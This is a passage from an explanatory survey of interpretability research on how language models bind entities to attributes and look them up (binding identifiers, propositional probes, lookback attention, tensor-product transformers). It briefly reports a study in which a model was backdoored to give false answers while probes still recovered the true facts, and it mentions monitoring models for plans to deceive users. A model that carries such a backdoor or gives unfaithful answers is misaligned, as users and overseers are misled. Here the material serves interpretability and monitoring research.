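The fits also do not show whether role-filler structure underlies linear probes, because Zhang and McCoy used vectors long enough to fit unrelated pairs (at least 128 numbers for each of 82 words, and four for each of three roles).

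Withholding pairs from the fitting distinguishes the two accounts, as it did in McCoy and colleagues' work. Zhang and McCoy withheld seven nouns from the subject role and seven others from the object role when fitting the three sentence-vector models. The average R² was 0.973 on sentences without withheld pairs and 0.951 on sentences with them. If the pair vectors were unrelated, R² should have fallen much further, so in these models, at least, a noun's subject and object vectors are systematically related.

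A probe like the one for Othello is poorly suited to this test. If C3 never held an opponent's disc in the training boards, the probe would learn not to give that answer for C3, regardless of the model's vectors. Similarly, the four central squares are never empty in the ordinary game, and Lee and colleagues found that these squares were outliers in the probe's matrix. A method that reconstructs the vectors avoids this problem because it doesn't choose between possible answers.

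## Binding identifiers in language models

When a text describes several people in the same terms, a reader must remember which facts belong to which person, as well as understand who does what in each sentence. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) studies this with short passages. One passage includes the sentences "Alice lives in the capital city of France" and "Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand". Asked which city Bob lives in, a language model should answer "Bangkok". It can learn in training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but only the passage connects Bob with Thailand, so the vectors the model computes for the passage must record that connection.

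Feng and Steinhardt call the people entities and the countries attributes. They propose that the model marks the two members of each pair with matching tags, or binding identifiers:

1. The model gives each pair an identifier, here 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second, which doesn't depend on the particular name or country.
2. The vector for "Alice" encodes the name and identifier 0, and the vector for "Bob" encodes the name and identifier 1.
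3. The vector for "France" encodes the country and identifier 0, and the vector for "Thailand" encodes the country and identifier 1.
4. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the attribute whose identifier matches Bob's.

### Replacing and moving vectors

The hypothesis makes two predictions, which Feng and Steinhardt tested mainly on the 30-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's 2023 model. The first, factorizability, is that a vector can be replaced by one from another passage if both contain the same identifier. Suppose a second passage puts Carol in Italy and Dan in Japan. Italy is in the first pair, so its vector should contain identifier 0. If this vector replaces the one for France in the original passage, the model should place Alice in Rome and leave Bob in Bangkok. Replacements of this kind changed the answers as predicted. If the vector for Italy had instead recorded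 that Italy was Carol's country, the replacement would have given the model no information connecting Italy with Alice.

The second prediction, position independence, is that the model matches identifiers, not places in the text. LLaMA uses position only when it computes attention weights, so Feng and Steinhardt could make it treat a vector as if it came from elsewhere in the passage. They gradually shifted the positions of the two names until the names had swapped places, and did the same with the countries. If the pairing had depended on place, the answers would have switched, but they hardly changed. Countries in later positions became somewhat more probable, whichever person the question was about. The researchers treat this as a bias unrelated to binding and correct for it in their accuracy figures.

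### Exchanging identifiers by addition

The simplest way for a vector to encode both a word and an identifier is to add a vector for each. If e is an entity, a is an attribute and k is the number of their pair, then:

- entity vector = f_E(e) + b_E(k)
- attribute vector = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here f is the content and b is the identifier. Nobody can observe b directly, but its change from one pair to the next is easy to estimate. Feng and Steinhardt subtracted the vectors of first entities from those of second entities and averaged the result over 500 samples with different names, so that the names roughly cancelled out. They did the same for attributes. Adding the average difference to the first entity's vector and subtracting it from the second's should then exchange their identifiers. The table gives the model's accuracy when the right answers are still those of the original passage:

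| Vectors edited | First entity | Second entity | First entity, random edit | Second entity, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 | – | – |
| Attributes | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Entities | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Accuracy fell to almost zero, which means the model consistently gave the other person's answer. A model that was merely damaged by the edit would have guessed between the two countries, with an accuracy of about 0.5. Swapping the identifiers on both sides restored the original pairs, and random vectors of the same length had no effect.

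The same edit works whatever the names are, which is evidence against the model using an unrelated feature for each combination of name and pair, such as "Alice in the first pair" and "Carol in the first pair". If it did, the change needed to move a name from the first pair to the second would differ from name to name, and an average change would be of little use.

The identifiers also seem to occupy a continuous space rather than form a fixed set of labels. When Feng and Steinhardt erased the difference between the two pairs' identifiers in a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, accuracy fell to chance. They then added various mixtures of identifier differences taken from passages about three people. Accuracy recovered whenever the two pairs received mixtures that were far enough apart, even if some of the mixture weights were negative. When the mixtures were close together, the model still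 mixed up the pairs.

### Other tasks and an exception

Identifiers also carried over between tasks. For passages about three people, Feng and Steinhardt erased the identifiers and put in differences estimated from other material:

| Source of the identifier differences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same task | 0.88 |
| All names first, then all countries | 0.87 |
| People and the foods they like | 0.80 |
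| Colours and shapes | 0.71 |
| Names and short biographies | 0.47 |
| Random vectors | 0.31 |
| Nothing added | 0.30 |

Chance is 0.33. The second row matters because its passages put all four names in one sentence, as in "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively", so the tag can't just mark which words share a sentence. The low score for biographies is less surprising, since each biography is many tokens long and the method edits single tokens.

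Exchanging identifiers worked better in larger models of both the LLaMA and Pythia families. The 65-billion-parameter LLaMA even used the exchanged pairs in further reasoning. One question required the model to go from Elizabeth to France, from France to Paris, and from Paris to the favourite colour of the person living there. Accuracy measured against the original pairing was 0.73 to 0.79 before the edit, 0.24 to 0.28 after an exchange on one side, and 0.71 to 0.77 after an exchange on both.

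Multiple-choice questions are an exception. Feng and Steinhardt gave a fine-tuned model, Tulu-13b, a list in which option C was "Negative" and option A was "Positive", followed by a film review to classify. They then replaced only the vectors for the end of each option's text and the space after it with those from a second list, in which the letters were swapped. These tokens were the same in both lists, and the options came in the same order, so their identifiers should have matched too. Yet the replacement almost completely switched the model's answers to the other letters. The vector for an option must therefore have contained its letter, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding.

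### Why addition is enough

Adding tags would not work if a single vector had to hold the whole passage. The sum for the original passage would be:

(Alice + b_E(0)) + (France + b_A(0)) + (Bob + b_E(1)) + (Thailand + b_A(1))

If Alice lived in Thailand and Bob in France, the same eight vectors would be grouped differently, but their sum would be identical. A tensor product representation avoids this by multiplying each filler by its role before adding. The full-stop vectors that McCoy and colleagues decomposed need a similar operation, because each has to encode several words and keep them distinguishable.

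A transformer keeps a separate vector for each token, so the identifier added to "France" stays in the vector for "France" and cannot be confused with the one added to "Thailand". A sequence of separate vectors is itself a simple tensor product representation whose roles are the token positions. The network's architecture provides these positions, so training only has to produce the identifiers.

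An attention head can compare tags by multiplication even though the model stores them by addition. The head multiplies a query vector from one token, entry by entry, with a key vector from another and adds up the products. Suppose identifier 0 appears as (1, −1) in both vectors and identifier 1 as (−1, 1). Matching identifiers then score 2, and different ones score −2. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, looked for such matches in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and traced features involved in binding to small parts of the query and key spaces.

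### Reading out whole propositions

If a probe can detect matching identifiers, it can recover complete facts from a model's vectors. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) did this with Tulu-2-13b, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. They looked for a matrix H that makes the product b_E(k)ᵀ H b_A(k′) large only when k = k′.

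To find H, they moved the identifiers of two pairs to their midpoint, so that the model could only guess between the two attributes. They then calculated which small changes to an entity's vector and an attribute's vector would together make the right answer more probable. The result is a matrix of second derivatives. Fifty of the 5,120 dimensions in the model's vectors were enough to exchange identifiers, even in passages about three people, although the calculation used passages about two.

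The finished probe first uses linear probes to find the names, countries, occupations and foods in a passage. For each country, occupation or food, it then picks the name whose vector matches best under H, which produces propositions such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos).

Feng and colleagues trained the word probes on template sentences. They tested the whole system on new templates, on short stories based on similar facts, and on Spanish translations of such stories. Each passage contained six facts about two people, and the table gives the share of passages where the system got all six right. In the last three rows, the text began with "Always answer the opposite."

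| Passages | Asking the model | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Short stories | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Spanish stories | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Templates, opposite | 0.07 | 0.98 |
| Short stories, opposite | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Spanish stories, opposite | 0.06 | 0.24 |

Most of the probes' failures on Spanish stories probably come from the word probes rather than from binding. The probe for foods, for instance, found the right words in only 58 per cent of these stories. If the four word probes failed independently, they would find every word in about 35 per cent of stories, which is not far above the final accuracy of 26 per cent.

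The instruction to answer the opposite changed the model's answers but hardly affected the probes. Feng and colleagues call such answers unfaithful, although a model that gives opposite answers on request is arguably just following instructions. Their backdoor test avoids this difficulty. They trained the model to answer questions about Spanish passages wrongly, and its answers then had no overlap with the true facts, while the probes' propositions still had an average overlap of 0.68, where 1 means identical sets. In a third test, on gender stereotypes about occupations, the probes were less biased than the model's answers but not free of bias, so stereotypes may already affect which items the model binds together.

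The match scores were less reliable for more than two people. With three, they did not clearly separate the second person from the third.

### Identifiers as order of mention

Numbering the pairs 0 and 1 raises the possibility that an identifier is simply a count. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, tested this with lists of seven objects in boxes, such as one that starts with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. A question about one box followed each list, and they analysed the vector for that box's letter in the question. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, one direction in these vectors tracked the order in which the boxes appeared. When they moved the vector for Z one step along that direction, the model answered "stone" instead of "coffee", and after two steps it answered "map". Some steps repeated or skipped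 an object. Their explanation is that each place in the order covers a range of values.

This is compatible with position independence because order of mention isn't the same as position in the text. When Dai and colleagues put filler text such as "I will find out that" in front of the list, every box moved to a later position but kept its place in the order. The value along the ordering direction had almost no correlation with the length of the filler text. Feng and Steinhardt also moved vectors only after the model had computed them. A model could count the boxes as it processes the text, store each box's number in its vector, and answer without using the vectors' positions.

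The ordering direction doesn't seem to depend on whether two items belong together. Dai and colleagues rewrote the lists so that the objects were no longer inside the boxes, as in "the bell and Box F are scattered around". The order of the objects still correlated strongly with that of the boxes, only slightly less than before. So the model appears to number items whether or not the text relates them, and in simple lists the numbers happen to identify the pairs. The study examined only vectors in the question, so it doesn't show how the model numbers items in the passage.

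### Pairs, relations and roles

A role such as subject or agent specifies what a filler does, whereas an identifier only marks two items as belonging together. In an example from Dawlah and colleagues, someone monitoring an AI system would want to know whether the model is planning to deceive its user or the user is planning to deceive the model. The two are paired in either case, so an identifier alone can't show who is deceiving whom. Order of mention can't show this either, because a passive sentence can reverse the order and keep the roles.

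This limitation doesn't show in the passages about Alice and Bob, because a person can live in a country but not the reverse. The propositional probes rely on the same fact. They infer the relation from the type of attribute, so every country produces a LivesIn proposition, and "Alice left Laos" would presumably produce one too. Feng and colleagues therefore list role-filler binding among the things future probes would need to extract.

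Identifiers can resolve an ambiguity that grammatical roles alone cannot. In Fodor and Pylyshyn's example "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally", features such as Mary-object don't show which of the two women John loves. The ambiguity disappears if John and Mary share one identifier and Bill and Sally share another. To handle such sentences, a network needs something like a role to distinguish the members of a pair and something like an identifier to distinguish the pairs.

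Feng and Steinhardt had tested three-part facts, such as Carol from Italy liking arts, but one part stayed the same throughout each passage, so the model still only had to keep pairs apart. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used richer passages with newer models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B. In one passage, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. Each city has two numbers, one for the person and one for the relation, so Berlin has 2 for Jose and 2 for place of residence.

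A linear method recovered both numbers from a city's vector almost perfectly, using two to five directions. The cities formed a rough grid when plotted along the best two directions, with people along one axis and relations along the other. Dai and colleagues then moved the vectors around this grid. Each city scored highest as an answer when its vector was in the cell for its own person and relation, and its score fell as the vector moved away.

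They also asked analogy questions, such as "Sean is to Perm as Jose is to what?" Moving the example city to the next relation on the grid lowered the original answer's score and raised the score of Jose's city for that next relation.

The relation number is closer to a role, because "place of residence" applies to Sean and Jose alike. It also reflects more than position in the sentence, since shuffling the facts about later people left the grid largely intact and relations with similar meanings had similar vectors. But relations are numbered in the order a passage introduces them, so place of birth could be 1 in one passage and 2 in another, whereas a role in a tensor product representation always has the same vector.

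It is also unclear how far the grid generalizes across subjects. Directions fitted to one subject, such as cities, gave mixed results on others. The fit improved when Dai and colleagues added a correcting shift to the vectors, but they calculated a separate shift for each cell. Anyone applying the shift must already know the person and relation, so the improvement is weak evidence of a common structure.

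### Matching identifiers in newer models

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied how language models track boxes whose contents change. In their passages, Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, and an instruction then swaps the contents. They found that the models mostly keep the original pairs and apply the swap when they reach a question.

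Oh and Demberg also tested whether the models match identifiers at that point. In a small group of attention heads, they shifted the identifier in the query vector, in the key vectors of the boxes and objects, or in both. If the heads match identifiers, a shift on one side should redirect their attention to another pair, and shifting both should cancel out. The table shows how often their strongest attention moved to the other pair:

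| Model | Random edit (%) | Query (%) | Keys (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 47 | 31 | 12 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8 | 4 | 14 | 8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5 | 1 | 30 | 34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 6 | 36 | 27 |

Only Gemma 2 follows the predicted pattern clearly. In the Llama models, shifting the keys redirected attention but shifting the query did not, and the two shifts did not cancel out when combined. Oh and Demberg edited only a few heads and assumed that identifiers are linear, so one would expect weaker effects than in the 2023 experiments. But this doesn't explain why shifting the keys and shifting the query have such different effects in Llama. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that models use several lookup mechanisms at once, which may be part of the reason.

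## How language models look up bound items

A stored binding is useful only if the network can find it again. To say where Bob lives, a language model has to connect "Bob" in the question to "Thailand" several sentences earlier. In a conventional computer, a variable is an address in memory, and reading that address returns the value, whatever it is. Transformers have no built-in operation like this, but they do have attention heads, which compare a vector at one token with the vectors at earlier tokens and copy information from those that match.

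### Lookbacks

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out how Llama 3 70B uses attention in this way. They wrote short stories in which two characters act without seeing each other. In a simplified example, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains.

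The basic pattern, which they call a lookback, starts when the model copies one piece of information, such as "second character", to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token next to something the model may need later, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the token where the model needs the answer. An attention head matches the pointer with the address and brings the payload forward. The question about Carla takes two lookbacks:

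1. The model numbers the characters, the objects and the drinks by order of mention, so "Carla", "cup" and "coffee" each count as the second of their kind.
2. It copies the numbers for Carla and the cup to the vector for "coffee", where they serve as addresses. The payload is coffee's own number.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, copies of their numbers reach the final token and serve as pointers. They match the addresses at "coffee", and the model retrieves "second drink".
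4. "Second drink" now serves as a pointer itself. It matches the number stored at "coffee", and this time the model retrieves the word.

To test the last step, Prakash and colleagues used a second story with new drinks and the reverse order, so that Carla's cup came first and contained tea. They copied the final token's vector from this story into the original one. The answer should be "tea" if the vector contained the word, and "beer", which is wrong for both stories, if it contained only "first drink". Copying at layers 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer", and copying after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 test cases. The vector evidently contains the drink's place in the order first, and the model replaces this with the word a few layers later.

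To test the earlier steps, the experimenters swapped the two drinks' numbers in their vectors, and the answer switched to the other drink. Changing the numbers at the characters and objects had the same effect, but only if the drinks' vectors were kept fixed. Otherwise the pointers and addresses changed together and still matched, just as swapping identifiers on both sides had restored the original pairs in Feng and Steinhardt's experiments.

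If the story says that Bob can see what Carla does, a third lookback seems to make information about her actions available for answering questions about him. Because the stories had only two characters, the experiment could not establish exactly what the payload was.

A pointer can consist of more than one number. Dai and colleagues propose that when the model answers one of their analogy questions about people and cities, it takes the relation's number from the example and the person's number from the name in the question, then combines them at the final token. Shifting either number at that token changed the answer's score as they predicted.

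### Three ways to find an item in a list

With two characters, order of mention is enough to identify everything in the story. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested whether it is still enough in lists of up to 20 groups. Their method needs two prompts:

- **Original:** Ann likes ale, Joe likes jam, Pete likes pie, and Tim likes tea. What does Tim like?
- **Alternative:** Joe likes ale, Ann likes pie, Pete likes jam, and Tim likes tea. What does Ann like?

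They copied the final token's vector from the alternative prompt into the original one, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer. They had arranged the lists so that each possible lookup mechanism would then give a different answer:

| Mechanism | What the copied vector specifies | Answer from the original list |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | Jam |
| Lexical | Whatever goes with "Ann" | Ale |
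| Reflexive | The word "pie" itself | Pie |
| None (the copy has no effect) | – | Tea |

The positional mechanism finds an item by its group's place in the list, and the lexical mechanism finds it by the word used in the question. The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that originates from the item and leads back to it. The model needs this pointer for questions like "Who likes tea?" when the text includes "Tim likes tea". A token's vector can't draw on later tokens, so the vector for "Tim" contains no information about "tea", and searching for "tea" won't find it. But the vector for "tea" can store a pointer to "Tim", which the model retrieves through the word "tea" in the question and uses to find "Tim".

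The model could also have answered "pie" because the copied vector contained the answer itself rather than a pointer to it. To rule this out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the alternative prompt so that Ann liked cod, which the original list didn't mention. Copying the vector at the same layer did not make the model answer "cod", but copying it one layer later did. At the earlier layer, the vector must have contained a pointer, which works only if the list has a matching word.

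In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined nearly all of Gemma 2 2B's answers when it pointed to the first or last group, but only about 20 per cent when it pointed to the middle. The other mechanisms mattered more there. The lexical mechanism dominated when the answer was the last item in its group, the reflexive mechanism dominated when it was the first, and both contributed when it was in between. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and in ten tasks. They tested all nine models on two of the tasks, but only two of the smaller models on all ten.

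The positional signal is less precise in the middle of a list. If the copied vector pointed to the tenth group, for example, the model often chose a group near the tenth. Probes could easily tell the first and last groups apart by their vectors, but the vectors for the middle groups overlapped, and the overlap grew with the length of the list. This explains why experiments with two or three pairs had found order of mention sufficient, but not why training leaves the middle positions so similar. Filler text made the signal even less precise, and with 10,000 tokens of filler, hardly any positional information remained for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

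### How well the three mechanisms predict answers

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a formula that gives each group i in the list a score:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex · [i = l] + w_ref · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups to which the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point. N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ depends on where p is in the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The formula thus adds one broad hump and two sharp spikes. The researchers fitted the weights to Gemma 2 2B's behaviour on one task and compared the predicted probabilities with the model's average probabilities, on a scale where 1 means identical:

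| Version of the formula | Similarity to the model |
|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.94–0.96 |
| Positional only, as a bell curve | 0.69–0.84 |
| Positional only, as a single group | 0.42–0.46 |
| The same probability for every group | 0.44–0.57 |

The paper compares the full formula, which averages 0.95, with an exact positional lookup, which averages 0.44. This comparison overstates the importance of the lexical and reflexive mechanisms, because the exact lookup puts all its probability on one group and gets no credit for a near miss. Allowing for the blur in positional lookup closes more than half of the gap. The 0.95 measures how closely the formula matches average probabilities when the experimenters set the mechanisms against one another, not the share of answers the formula gets right. In further tests, the model consistently gave the right answer when the mechanisms pointed to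 the same item.

### How design and training change the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that their results point to a universal strategy, but all their models receive information about position in the same way at every layer. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, repeated the experiment on 22 models, including newer ones such as Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, whose layers differ in how they handle position. The ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive answers combined was at least 0.59 in all 13 models of the older design and at most 0.53 in the nine others. Positional answers made up 65 per cent of the three kinds in Qwen2.5 72B but only 22 per cent in the smallest Gemma 4 model.

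These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models with the same training. Removing position information from the layers that can attend to the whole text lowered the ratio from 0.30 to 0.14. A probe's accuracy at reading an item's place in the list fell from 94.8 to 82.7 per cent, while its accuracy at reading the item's partner stayed at about 99 per cent.

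Changing the mixture also made the models better at one task and worse at another. The score for finding several values at once rose from 35.0 to 80.8, but the score for picking out one key from others that shared two of its four words fell from 84.6 to 57.4.

Training, as well as design, affects how a model looks up bound items. Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, trained a small transformer to find the label of a coloured shape in lists of up to eight shapes. It learned to do this perfectly from text, relying almost entirely on the positional mechanism, but its accuracy on longer lists was only 37.2 per cent. They then trained it further on pictures of the shapes, then on a mixture of pictures and text. Its accuracy on longer text lists rose to 69.5 per cent, and it now relied mainly on content.

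They argue that a shape's place in a picture is a poor predictor of its place in a sequence, so a positional shortcut no longer works. If so, varying the positions in text should also help. A model trained on text with meaningless tokens between the pairs did improve, reaching 57.5 per cent on longer lists. Training on both text and pictures reached 83.6 per cent, so pictures must contribute something more.

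### Binding objects in images

Models that accept images have a vision encoder, which turns a picture into a grid of vectors for the language model to process alongside the text. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked five such models questions about rows and columns of three items, such as what colour the square to the left of another was. The lookup resembled the one for drinks. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the final token's vector specified that square's place in the row at layers 20 to 22 and its colour in later layers.

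The information about place extended beyond the squares. When Cui and colleagues exchanged only the vectors for the left and right squares, the answer did not reliably change. It did change when they exchanged the whole strips of the picture that contained the squares, including the blank background. In text, by contrast, an item's identifier is mostly in the vectors of one or a few tokens. When the researchers removed order information from the encoder's vectors, the language model rebuilt some of it in its middle layers. Its accuracy fell but stayed above chance.

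They then strengthened the encoder's signal in photographs, where the models had to say whether one object was to the left or right of another, or above or below it. Accuracy rose from 53 to 72 per cent in Gemma 3 4B and from 60 to 82 per cent in Qwen2-VL-2B, compared with 57 and 65 per cent when they strengthened random directions. For these figures they chose the strength separately for each photograph, which could inflate the gains, but the gains persisted when they chose it using other photographs. Weak order signals therefore seem to cause many of these models' mistakes about where things are.

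Measuring accuracy alone can also miss weak binding. *Vision-Language Models are Fragile Multilingual Associators* (2026) reports that binding can weaken across languages while accuracy stays near its maximum.

### Bindings that models store but do not use

In all these tasks, the pairs stay the same throughout the text. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied stories in which the pairs change as someone puts objects into boxes and takes them out. The language models they tested gathered the relevant instructions only when they reached the question, rather than updating a record after each instruction as a conventional program would.

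To handle "Remove the jar from Box 2", the models mark the jar as removed. Probes could read which object had left which box from the vectors for both the object and the box. But when Tang and colleagues erased this information from the box's vector, the model still left out the jar, whereas erasing it from the jar's vector brought the jar back. The mark that the models use is therefore attached to the object, not to the pairing of object and box. This works as long as every object is in only one box, as in the standard test. Tang and colleagues predicted three situations in which it should fail, and measured how often the models wrongly left out the object:

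| Situation | CodeLlama 13B (%) | Llama 3.1 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "Remove the hat from Box 0", when the hat is in Box 3 | 84 | 49 |
| "Remove the pill from Box 0", when Box 3 also has a pill | 56 | 27 |
| Removing the peach and later putting it in another box | 62 | 1 |

The instruction about the hat is odd and might confuse a human reader too. The two-pill case is clearer, because nothing in the instruction suggests that the pill in Box 3 is gone. Erasing the mark restored the missing hat or pill in 59 to 74 per cent of the failures. The larger model made fewer of these errors, and newer models may make fewer still.

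Bogdan and Lindsey found another case in Qwen3-32B of information that goes unused for some questions. When the model reads a list of characters, the vectors for each character also encode the previous character's trait. If Alice is tall and Bob comes next, a probe can read "tall" from Bob's vectors. The model uses this information to answer "Who came after Alice?", but altering it had practically no effect on the model's answers about whether anyone was tall or which character was tall.

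The probe used almost unrelated directions for the same trait depending on whether it belonged to the current character or the previous one. This is compatible with a tensor product representation, which can give a filler a different direction in each role. However, if both sets of directions came from the same filler vectors, the similarities between traits should follow a similar pattern in each set, and the two patterns correlated at only 0.34. This is weak evidence against shared fillers, because a further linear transformation could distort the patterns, and a probe's weights reflect the underlying vectors only indirectly.

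### A transformer that learns to follow variables

Nobody can easily watch a large language model acquire its lookup mechanisms. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer from scratch on programs of 17 lines. Each line but the last sets a variable to a digit or to another variable, and the last asks for a variable's value. If the program includes k = 2, j = k and w = j, the value of w is 2. The chains had up to four steps, and every program also contained irrelevant ones. The network learned in three stages:

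- In the first 800 training steps, it learned only to answer with a digit, and was right about 12 per cent of the time.
- Between steps 1,200 and 14,000, its accuracy jumped to 56 per cent. It mostly gave the number on the first line, or sometimes the second, which often works because long chains tend to start early in the program.
- Between steps 34,000 and 105,400, it learned to follow the chains, and its accuracy rose above 99.9 per cent.

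To see how the final network does this, Wu and colleagues changed the digit at the start of a chain and tracked the effects on the network's vectors. In the example, the 2 would pass from k = 2 to the line j = k, then to w = j, and finally to the question, moving to later layers at each step. One attention head helped with both the second and third steps, which suggests that the network represents them in similar ways. The digit and the variable's name also occupied separate small parts of each vector. Swapping only the digit part between two programs changed the answer as expected 92 per cent of the time, and swapping the name part did so 87 per cent of the time.

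The trained network still uses the shortcut it learned early in training. If the answer is on the first line and the chain has more than one step, an early layer moves the digit directly to the final token. The general mechanism overrides the shortcut when the shortcut would give the wrong answer.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the network uses its vectors as an addressable memory, and that symbolic computation can emerge from operations on continuous vectors without built-in support for symbols. The separate parts for names and values support this well. However, a conventional program can follow a chain of any length by repeating one operation, while this network moves to later layers as it follows a chain, so its 12 layers limit how long a chain it can follow.

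### Comparison with a classical lookup

The lookback experiments are good evidence for something like variables. The code for "first drink" retrieves beer in one story and tea in another, and it still works when experimenters move it between stories. A network that had memorised a separate response for every combination of character and drink would not need such a code.

A classical system can have several lookup mechanisms. A database, for example, can index the same records by number and by name, and either index is sufficient on its own. The three mechanisms in a language model also lead to the same item in an ordinary prompt, but they compensate for one another's limitations. The positional mechanism is imprecise in the middle of a list, and the lexical one can't retrieve an item that comes before the word in the question. The reflexive mechanism would be unnecessary in a system that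 could go back and add "tea" to its entry for Tim.

Defenders of the Classical view could treat the blur as a hardware limitation, since people also remember the first and last items of a list best, and Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a network might implement a Classical machine. This reply works less well for the two pills. A model that removes the pill from both boxes has applied the instruction to the pill in general rather than to the pill in one particular box, and sharper vectors would not correct that. The reply also works less well for the shortcut in the network that Wu and colleagues trained, because a system with a reliable general rule for variables would not need a separate rule for the first line.

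## Neurocompositional computing and networks with built-in roles

Language models learned their binding identifiers and lookup mechanisms in training, without anyone designing them. Some researchers instead build roles into a network and test whether it then handles new combinations better. Smolensky, McCoy and colleagues (2022) make the general case for this approach in *Neurocompositional computing*, based on two principles they believe any system with human-level cognition must respect.

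### Continuity and compositionality

The continuity principle says that a system encodes and processes information with numbers that can vary by arbitrarily small amounts. Words with similar uses then get similar vectors, so what a network learns about "lock" carries over to "fasten". Continuity also allows a network to learn through many small adjustments. The compositionality principle says that encodings of complex things are built from encodings of simpler things, and that a system processes the whole by combining its results for the parts. This is how someone who knows "lock" and "-able" can understand "lockable" the first time they see it.

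The brain seems to compute with continuous quantities, yet the best descriptions of grammar and reasoning use discrete symbols. Smolensky and colleagues call this the central paradox of cognition. They argue that twentieth-century symbolic AI was compositional but rigid because it lacked continuity, while neural networks of the same period were continuous but handled new combinations poorly because they lacked compositionality.

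They argue that joining a symbolic machine to a separate neural one would not be enough, because a single representation can need both properties. For example, they analyse the t in the French "petit ami" as belonging partly to each word. A TPR allows this because the vector halfway between two role vectors is also a usable role vector. They call computing that respects both principles neurocompositional.

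### Explaining the progress of AI

Smolensky and colleagues claimed that the two most successful network designs of the 2010s already used neurocompositional computing to a limited extent. Convolutional networks, the standard design for images at the time, analyse small patches of a picture and combine the results to analyse larger patches. Transformers let each word draw information from others, which amounts to a graph with the words as its nodes. But an ordinary transformer doesn't store this graph, so later layers can't look up which word a piece of information came from or why it was moved. Smolensky and colleagues therefore called these designs the first generation and expected a second, with explicit role vectors, to do better.

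The simplest evidence comes from a task in which networks copy five digits. The training data excluded every sequence with a digit in the place matching its value, such as a 1 in first place or a 2 in second place. Each of three kinds of network was trained 100 times. No recurrent network learned to copy all possible sequences perfectly, but about a third of the standard transformers did, as did over two thirds of the transformers with built-in roles. The transformers with built-in roles also needed far fewer examples.

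They also reviewed larger systems. One answered questions about short stories, and its lead over the previous best system grew as the experimenters showed it certain characters' names in fewer kinds of question. Another translated English descriptions into programs of up to 55 commands.

AI's progress is usually attributed to more data and computing power. Smolensky and colleagues accept that both mattered, and in a longer tutorial, *Neurocompositional computing in human and machine intelligence* (2022), they say only that these were not the sole causes. The effects of scale and compositional structure are hard to separate using the historical record. Transformers process all the words of a training text in parallel, which makes it practical to train them on much more data than recurrent networks, so their success could be due to scale even if their graphs contributed nothing. The label "compositional"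 is also rather easy to apply after the fact, because almost any network with several layers combines results for parts into results for wholes. The copying experiment avoids the first problem by training every network on the same data, but the task is very small, and the three networks differ in more than their degree of compositional structure.

### Attention with role vectors

The transformer with built-in roles comes from Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing the Transformer with Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving*. They call it the TP-Transformer, and it changes what an attention head does with the information it retrieves:

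1. As usual, the head matches a query with keys and retrieves a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors. This average is the filler.
2. The head also computes a role vector from the vector of the token that is asking. Training determines the roles, and nobody specifies what they should mean.
3. The head multiplies the filler by the role, number by number.
4. The layer applies a matrix to each head's product and adds up the results. With eight heads, this gives a structure with eight constituents.

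Suppose a digit retrieves the vector for a division sign, (2, 1). If the digit is in the numerator, its role might be (1, 1), and the product is (2, 1). If it is in the denominator, its role might be (1, −1), and the product is (2, −1). Later layers can therefore use the product to distinguish the two relations between digit and sign. An ordinary head would pass on (2, 1) in both cases, and the network would have to record the difference elsewhere. As with the recurrent networks, multiplying the vectors element by element saves space but doesn't guarantee clean unbinding.

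Schlag and colleagues trained the network on 120 million school and university maths problems of 56 kinds. The table gives its accuracy on new problems within the range of the training data and on problems beyond it:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Within range (%) | Beyond range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 44.2 | 79.5 | 53.3 |
| TP-Transformer | 49.1 | 81.9 | 54.7 |
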